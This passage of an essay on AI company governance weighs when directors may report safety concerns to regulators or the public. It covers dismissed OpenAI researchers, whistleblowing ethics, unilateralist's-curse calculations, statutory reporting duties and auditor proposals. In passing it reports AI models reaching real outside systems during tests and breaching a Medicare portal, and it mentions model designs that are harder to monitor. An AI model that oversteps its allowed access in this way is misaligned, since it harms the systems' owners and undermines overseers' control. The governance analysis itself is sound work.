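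Christiano also said that AI developers should stop improving their training algorithms until their security is better, which might take six to twelve months. He did not say whether he had proposed this to the committee or what anyone at OpenAI thought of it.

### The dismissed researchers' letter

Around 1 October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It told the Wall Street Journal that they had violated its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". According to Nolan, the allegation was that they had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI later called their conduct a "breach of trust" (SecurityWeek, *OpenAI Fires 3 Safety Researchers in Dispute Over AI Risks*, 2026) and said the firings were not about safety concerns or speaking out.

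The following week the three wrote to the Safety and Security Committee and two other OpenAI bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni asked OpenAI to:

- keep its public promise to give outside safety auditors access like that of employees
- avoid developments that make it harder to monitor what its models are doing
- reaffirm publicly that staff can raise concerns inside and outside the company, and set clear rules for working with outside safety groups
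- share the letter widely inside the company

Korbak, Balesni and Wang also denied most of what they thought OpenAI suspected. They said they were not the source of an article in The Information about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. Korbak, who had been the technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, said he had followed the existing policies while the company was writing new ones. Balesni, who had worked with other companies on keeping models monitorable, said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material and had consulted board members and senior executives while doing this work. Wang said she had opened an executive's email by accident, because IT had failed to remove access she no longer needed, and had reported it within minutes. All three said nobody had ever asked them about a rumour involving a board-level memo.

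These accounts come from people defending their reputations, and OpenAI has not published the evidence against them. The public information is not enough to determine who is right.

The committee has not publicly replied. On 16 November OpenAI announced that METR and three other groups would begin assessing its models from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets terms for the assessors' conversations with employees, for resolving disputes and for publication, which partly meets the letter's first request. The announcement came from the company, not the committee, though the committee may have pushed for it or answered the letter privately. It may also have thought a public reply unwise, since the three might sue and California's attorney general had just served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena.

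The case has limited relevance to directors because it is largely about what the researchers' superiors had allowed. Employees get permission to share information from managers and company policy. Senior executives could probably have authorised Balesni's outside contacts, but a single board member could not. California employers can also generally dismiss staff without proving that they broke a rule, whereas Altman cannot dismiss Kolter or Christiano. The Foundation's board chooses its own members, though, so their colleagues could probably vote them out, as the board did to Altman in 2023.

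Statutes give employees more protection, but only if they report to the right recipient. Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI, who says California protects whistleblowers who report to the government or inside their company, but not those who tell private third parties or the press. METR is a private third party. SB 53 would probably have protected the researchers if they had reported a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, but it probably would not have protected a director who did the same.

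### What Anthropic's trustees have said

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have been even quieter about safety decisions. Their public statements have mostly concerned appointments. For example, when the trust appointed Reed Hastings to the board in May 2025, the trust's chair, Neil Buddy Shah, praised his leadership experience and philanthropy. Apart from the trustees' commentary in the company's Public Benefit Report, no serving trustee is known to have publicly explained a view on a particular model release or test result.

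Anthropic's trustees had much to comment on in 2026. In September the company disclosed a fourth case of a Claude model reaching real outside systems during a test, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down. The trustees may well have known more than the public did. Under Anthropic's safety policy of October 2024, managers who decided to release a model that crossed certain danger thresholds were to share the decision and the evidence behind it with the board and the trust before going ahead. The policy did not require the trustees to say afterwards whether they had agreed.

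For part of that year, Anthropic's trustees also had a legal reason to be cautious. A company preparing to sell shares must avoid public statements that could look like marketing the shares outside the prospectus, and lawyers usually tell insiders to say very little. Anthropic was in that position until its listing in November. But the trust has existed since 2023, and the trustees said little more before the offering.

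### Telling the silences apart

Judging by Christiano's lecture, the law probably did not stop Kolter from commenting on facts that OpenAI had already published. The two sit on the same committee and owe the Foundation the same duties, and OpenAI is not known to have objected when Christiano discussed the Hugging Face hack. Kolter might have had a good reason not to comment. Readers would take a statement from the chair as the committee's view, even if he called it personal, and the board may have agreed that he should leave public comment to the company. He may also simply have preferred not to comment.

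The law is a much better explanation for why neither of them has revealed things such as what managers told the committee about the Medicare portal, and when. It explains why individual members stay silent about these things, but not why the Foundation's board does, since the board could authorise a short statement.

If companies published their rules on who may speak, outsiders could more easily tell whether a committee member was silent because of a legal duty or by choice. A board policy could let members discuss incidents that are already public without revealing any secrets. Outsiders would then know that a member who still refused to comment had chosen not to.

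### The case for private oversight

Defenders of private oversight say that managers answer more frankly when they do not expect their answers to be published. An engineer may admit to a closed committee that a safeguard is weak, but would hesitate if the admission could reach customers, regulators and anyone suing the company. If committees published everything, managers might put less in writing, which would leave the committees less informed.

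There is decent evidence from central banking that committee members speak less openly when their discussions will be published. In 1993 the US Federal Reserve agreed to publish transcripts of its interest-rate meetings after a five-year delay. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found in 2008 that members then became less willing to voice disagreement in the discussion. In a study published in 2018, Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat also found more conformity. But they found that inexperienced members prepared more thoroughly and became more influential, which suggests that the discussion also became better informed.

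The argument is strongest for what individual managers say. It gives a committee little reason to hide how often it met, whether it learned of an incident before the public did, or whether it asked to delay a release. Kolter's testimony about the two delays revealed such facts, and it is hard to see how revealing them would make an engineer less candid.

Privacy also does not guarantee candour, as OpenAI's directors found when ChatGPT launched.

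## The arguments over telling a regulator and telling the public

The case for private oversight mainly counts against publication, and a confidential report to a government agency publishes nothing. Yet people often treat whether directors should "disclose" safety concerns as a single question. In *Whistleblowing, ethics of*, Boot (2022) distinguishes reports made inside an organisation, to a supervisory authority, and to the public through the media, and thinks the public ones raise the most ethical questions. Someone could consistently hold that the director in the biology example may tell an agency about the pathogen test but may not tell a newspaper.

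### Two claims and what each assumes

A competent authority is a public body that has responsibility for a problem and can do something about it. The argument that a director may inform one goes roughly like this:

1. The director has good evidence of a serious danger to people outside the company.
2. Those people cannot protect themselves, because they don't know about it.
3. The board has considered the danger and decided not to tell anyone who could help.
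4. The authority can check the evidence, keep it secret and do something useful with it.
5. A confidential report does the company little harm compared with the harm it might prevent.
6. So the director may make the report.

The five directors who voted to stay silent would probably dispute the fourth step, because access to the model is still restricted and an agency might have nothing to do until the safeguards are ready.

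The argument for telling everyone also needs a serious danger, a public that doesn't know and a board that won't act. But it has to add three more claims:

1. No authority can or will deal with the danger in time.
2. Members of the public could help to reduce the danger if they knew about it.
3. The benefit outweighs the damage to the company and the risk that someone misuses the information, even though nobody can take it back.

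The benefits of telling the public are much harder to establish than those of telling a regulator. If a model on sale is giving out instructions for making a pathogen, publicity might force the company to withdraw it. But if the model has not been released, members of the public could do little except write to a politician, whom the director could have told privately.

Publicity might also be valuable even if it prevents no particular harm. Voters are deciding how strictly to regulate AI, and they will decide badly if companies hide their worst results. This is a good argument for requiring companies to publish test results, but a weaker one for one director publishing a result this week, before the safeguards are ready.

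### When whistleblowing is justified

The best-known ethical test is a set of conditions from the business ethicist Richard De George, which the Ethics Centre's *Corporate whistleblowing* describes as the standard framework in the field. Lee, in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, quotes an early version, written about engineers and other workers in large corporations. Under that version, they may go public about a product's safety if the harm would be "serious and considerable", if they have told their superiors, and if they have exhausted the channels inside the company, "including going to the board of directors". They have a duty to go public only if they also have documents that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer and strong evidence that publicity will prevent the harm.

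De George's test for permission is too easy for a director to meet. An engineer has to work up through management to reach the board, but a director who loses a board vote has already exhausted the channels De George mentions and could call a journalist that night. It seems reasonable to expect more of a director, such as asking the board to reconsider, going to its safety committee and, if the law allows, telling whoever appointed them. A director should also need solid evidence before going public, because people will believe a director more readily than a junior engineer, so a false alarm would do more damage.

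De George's test for a duty to go public is much harder to meet. In the biology example, publicity might encourage someone to steal the model, so the director could hardly have strong evidence that going public would prevent harm, and would have no duty to do so under that test.

Bok (1980), in *Whistleblowing and Professional Responsibilities*, describes whistleblowers as sounding an alarm from within the organisation where they work. She finds that whistleblowing combines dissent, a breach of loyalty and an accusation. As dissenters, whistleblowers need to be accurate about the threat to the public. Because they are being disloyal, they should first look for other ways to solve the problem, and because they are accusing people, they should be fair to them. Fairness matters a lot in a boardroom dispute, because a director who writes that the board "hid a danger" accuses five colleagues of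 something discreditable when they may honestly have judged that silence was safer.

Some philosophers think there is no loyalty to breach. According to a textbook summary from Oxford University Press, Ronald Duska argues that a company isn't the kind of thing anyone can owe loyalty to. That may be right about employees who need a salary, but it doesn't fit directors, who volunteer for a position that legally requires loyalty.

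A more recent dispute is about whether whistleblowing should be a last resort. Ceva and Mokrosinska (2022), in *Failing Institutions, Whistle-Blowing, and the Role of the News Media*, summarise the usual view that people may go outside an organisation if its internal channels are missing or unusable, or have already failed. Bocchiola and Ceva (2021), in *Whistleblowing, or the Resistance to Institutional Wrongdoing from Within*, argue that an institution can also make whistleblowing an ordinary practice. *Whistleblowing and complicity in normative theorizing on political corruption* (2024) defends the usual view against a separate work on corruption that Ceva co-wrote. The disagreement looks smaller when telling a regulator is considered separately from telling the public. Confidential reports to a safety agency could become routine, much as companies already regularly report bad news to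 regulators, while publication could remain a last resort.

Ceva and Mokrosinska also question whether journalists are the natural people to tell. The public never appointed the press to represent it, most news organisations are private businesses, and nobody can hold them legally to account for how well they serve the public's right to know. Whether a newspaper is the best recipient therefore depends on the facts. It may well be for a story about fraud, but for one about a biology test it would need to find a specialist it could trust with the details.

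Most of these writers apply some version of five tests:

- Seriousness means how bad the harm would be, how likely it is and how many people it could affect.
- The evidence test asks what the director knows first-hand and whether an impartial expert would agree. A plan for making a pathogen that looks workable on paper might fail in a laboratory, so the director should find out who judged it workable and whether anyone repeated the test.
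- Trying internal routes means asking the board, its committees and, where lawful, the appointer to act, unless there is no time or they would destroy the evidence.
- A disclosure is necessary if nothing less damaging would work.
- The recipient should get only the facts it needs.

The argument for telling the public differs from the argument for telling a regulator mainly in whether the disclosure is necessary. If a confidential report would deal with the danger, publication is unnecessary, however serious the danger is. The European and Australian statutes reflect similar reasoning by requiring most whistleblowers to report to an authority before they go to a journalist.

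### The Right to Warn letter

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked or still worked at OpenAI, and six of those signed anonymously. They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from telling anyone except the companies that might be failing to address the risks, and that whistleblower laws concentrate on illegal conduct when many AI risks are not yet regulated. They asked companies to promise:

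- not to ban criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with equity that people have already earned
- to provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
- to let people raise concerns with those bodies or in public, as long as they protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed

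The signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous process exists, people should use it first. Until then, they wanted to remain free to go public.

None of the letter's requests are on behalf of directors, since it treats the board as somewhere to take a concern. Its principles could still apply to them, but the result would depend heavily on what counts as a "failed" process. If a process fails whenever the recipient disagrees, every outvoted director may go to the press. A more sensible definition is that a process has failed if the recipients refuse to look at the evidence, have a personal interest in hiding it or lack the power to act. Under that definition, five honest votes for silence would not be a failure, so the director would not be allowed to publish the concern. The director could still take it to a regulator, which the letter's third principle allows even if no process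 has failed.

The letter's case for going public is also weaker now than when it was written, because it relied on the absence of effective government oversight. California has since passed SB 53, and the EU's AI Office has opened its whistleblower channel. Neither is complete, but a director who ignored both and went straight to a newspaper would now find that harder to justify.

### Candour, secrets and weak regulators

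If managers think a director may call a regulator, they may tell the board less. One reply is that OpenAI's directors were poorly informed even while they kept quiet. This is true, but it doesn't show that managers would be as open with directors who talked.

A better reply is to limit what directors may report and to whom. If directors may tell only one named agency about a short list of extreme dangers, managers have little reason to be guarded about budgets, hiring or ordinary product flaws. Managers might still be tempted to hide the listed dangers, so they also need a duty to tell the board about them, like SB 53's rule that directors regularly receive the safety staff's reports. A rule this narrow could not cover publication, because a journalist can ask about anything.

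Another worry is that a disclosure could help attackers or competitors. Leaving out the technical details reduces this risk, but a public warning that a model can plan a pathogen would still show thieves that the model is worth stealing and show competitors how far the company has got. This precaution works much better for a confidential report, although government agencies can be hacked too. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that a clear reporting process can improve accountability while protecting trade secrets and security.

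Sceptics also say that regulators don't understand AI or can't do anything about it, which is true of some regulators. But a regulator doesn't need to understand a model as well as its developer to ask for the test report, hire a biologist and find out whether the director is right. A newspaper can rarely do that, because the company doesn't have to answer its questions.

Regulators' unwillingness to act may be a bigger problem than their lack of expertise. Lau and colleagues report that in September 2026 the White House preferred industry self-policing to new regulation, and President Trump called AI safety warnings a "hoax". A director could reasonably doubt that a federal agency would act, which is a reason to try California's attorney general, the AI Office or a member of Congress before concluding that no authority will help.

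Legislators could also create a body better suited to receiving disclosures. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examined whistleblowers from 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. Its findings suggest that a programme works better if it has enough staff and money, accepts anonymous reports, protects and rewards whistleblowers, and advises people who are still deciding whether to report. The study provides little evidence about people who stayed silent, because all 30 cases involve people who spoke. But advice before reporting would be particularly useful to directors, who may not know whether a document is privileged until it is too late.

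### Seven directors and the unilateralist's curse

Letting each director decide alone whether to disclose can produce too many disclosures, even if every director is sensible and well-meaning. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this the unilateralist's curse. It arises when any one member of a group can do something that affects everyone. Each member estimates whether the act would do good, and some estimates are too high. The act happens if even one member's estimate is high enough, so the outcome depends on whoever is most optimistic.

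Suppose that disclosing the biology test would do more harm than good, and that each of seven directors has a 5% chance of wrongly thinking it justified. If their errors are independent, the chance that all seven get it right is 0.95<sup>7</sup>, or about 70%, so the chance that at least one discloses is about 30%. In general, this chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>, where *p* is each person's chance of error and *N* is the number of people.

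The 5% figure is only an illustration. In the model that Bostrom and colleagues use, people rarely misjudge a disastrous act but often misjudge a mildly harmful one. If the harm is only as large as the typical error in one person's estimate, each director has about a 16% chance of misjudging the act, and the chance that at least one of seven misjudges it is about 70%.

One suggested remedy is to hold a majority vote and comply with it, while remaining free to disagree. The biology board has already voted, so on this view the two dissenters should say nothing. But majorities make mistakes too. Suppose now that disclosure is justified, and each director has a 60% chance of recognizing this. At least four of the seven will recognize it only about 71% of the time, so majority rule would suppress more than a quarter of justified warnings.

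There are also rules between these extremes. On the same assumptions, the results depend on how many directors must agree before anyone may disclose:

| Directors who must agree | Chance of disclosure when it is unjustified | Chance of disclosure when it is justified |
|---|---|---|
| One | 30% | Over 99% |
| Two | 4% | 98% |
| Three | 0.4% | 90% |
| Four, a majority | 0.02% | 71% |

Requiring a second director prevents most unjustified disclosures. If a board had 100 such disputes and disclosure was justified in ten, a one-director rule would produce about 27 unjustified disclosures and a two-director rule about four. Nearly all the justified disclosures would be made under either rule.

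These figures depend on the directors' errors being independent, which they are not. Directors read the same papers, hear the same briefing from the chief executive and talk to each other before they vote. If they all made exactly the same mistakes, the chance of an unjustified disclosure would be 5% under every rule and the chance of a justified one would be 60%, so a second opinion would add nothing. Real boards are somewhere between fully independent and identical errors. A second opinion is worth more when a director checks the facts separately, as Helen Toner did with the GPT-4 safety approvals.

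The model also assumes that everyone cares only about the common good. Directors also have duties to the company, and some own its shares, so a vote for silence is not purely a judgment about what is best for the public. The dissenters should take five votes against them seriously, but they can discount a vote cast to keep customers calm.

Bostrom and colleagues admit that some famous cases of whistleblowing seem to count against their principle. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought he should not. Bostrom and colleagues also admit that history does not clearly favour conformity, a point that *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasises, but they suggest that people may remember the successes of acting alone better than the failures. They also point out that if a group already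 has a strong bias against acting alone, urging more conformity would make things worse.

Company directors probably have such a bias. Speaking out can get them sued or removed from the board, and American directors hardly ever protest in public, even when they resign. The curse is therefore a better argument against giving every director a broad right to publish than against making it slightly easier to contact an agency.

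When a director reports confidentially, the agency also assesses the concern before anything becomes public. If an agency wrongly endorsed one mistaken report in ten, the 30% chance of an unjustified publication would fall to about 3%. A mistaken director would still waste the agency's time and might damage the company's relations with it, but those harms are easier to repair than the harms of an unjustified publication.

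### What companies must report anyway

A director has less reason to act alone if the company itself must report the danger. SB 53 requires developers to tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days for the first report, depending on the harm.

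Both laws mostly concern harm that has already happened, so the biology result is probably not an incident under either. OpenAI's breach of the Australian Medicare portal would probably not have been reportable under SB 53, because it injured nobody.

When large developers release a new model, SB 53 requires them to publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments, and the European code has them send the AI Office a fuller report by then. Large developers must also send California regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, which might cover the biology test if the company treated the result as that kind of risk. These duties offer some reassurance to a director who mainly fears that the company will hide the result for ever, but much less to one who thinks that the government needs to know this month.

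A company's legal duty to report also helps a director when the company ignores it, because the director then has a violation of law to report. Reporting that violation can qualify the director for the American immunity for disclosing trade secrets or for protection under the EU's Whistleblower Directive. A legislature that added dangerous test results to the list of reportable events would therefore help directors even if the law didn't mention them.

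### The auditors in the White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed a safety accord with President Trump. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The companies later agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim to" have an independent board committee review compliance by the January date, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

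A worried director could ask the board committee to have an auditor examine the biology test. The company will have agreed to share information with the auditor, so nothing would reach an unauthorised person. If the auditor agreed that the result was alarming, the majority would find it harder to dismiss the dissenters.

But the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). None of the dated commitments requires an auditor to tell the government what it finds. The controls the White House described are meant to stop models from unexpectedly getting into computer systems, so an auditor might not look at biology at all. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026), writing with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, adds that companies under a voluntary regime share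 only what they want to. All three have worked at an AI developer or helped whistleblowers, so they are not neutral, but the text of the accord supports them on this point.

Financial auditing offers a stronger model. Under American securities law, an auditor who finds a serious illegal act that managers have not remedied must report it to the board. The company then has one business day to inform the SEC. If it doesn't, the auditor must give the SEC its report, even if the auditor resigns. Under a similar rule for AI auditors, a director could raise a concern with the auditor, and the company or the auditor would have to report it outside the company if it was serious and managers did not remedy it. California made a start in September 2026 by passing SB 813 and AB 1405, which Lau and colleagues describe as frameworks for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors.

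### Ways to let directors contact an authority

No published proposal seems to be written specifically for directors who want to contact an authority without the board's consent. Existing proposals would need adapting, and they differ in what they would protect.

Congress could add directors to Senator Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act or to the matching amendment to the defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues defend the bill's standard of a "substantial and specific danger" on the grounds that it is familiar and that courts have not required a catastrophe to meet it. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), however, cautions that a specific danger may be hard to prove because experts disagree so much about AI risks. It describes an alternative that would also protect people who reasonably believe that a disclosure would make a catastrophic incident less likely.

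The alternative suits the biology example better, since it requires the director to consider what the agency could do with the report. It also sets a lower bar, so more directors would wrongly think they had met it. Those mistakes would be tolerable for confidential reports to an agency but not for publication.

Either version would mainly protect directors from retaliation, but they most need immunity from claims for breach of fiduciary duty. Delaware could grant this by amending its corporation statute so that a director who makes a confidential, good-faith report of a listed danger to a named authority does not breach any duty. A board could not repeal the statute in response to a director's dissent, and the change would cover both OpenAI and Anthropic at once. However, companies can move to another state, and Delaware has little incentive to upset companies that pay it fees.

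A company could do much the same without legislation by writing an exception to directors' duty of confidentiality into its charter. The companies most willing to do this are probably those whose directors need the exception least, but an attorney general could ask for one as a condition of approving a restructuring.

Legislators or companies could require two directors to sign the report, whichever route they choose. On the figures above, that would prevent most mistaken reports, and the two dissenters in the biology example could meet the requirement. The rule would need an exception for directors who sit alone on a safety committee or whose colleagues are all helping to hide the danger, perhaps allowing an outside expert or the company's safety auditor to sign instead of a second director.
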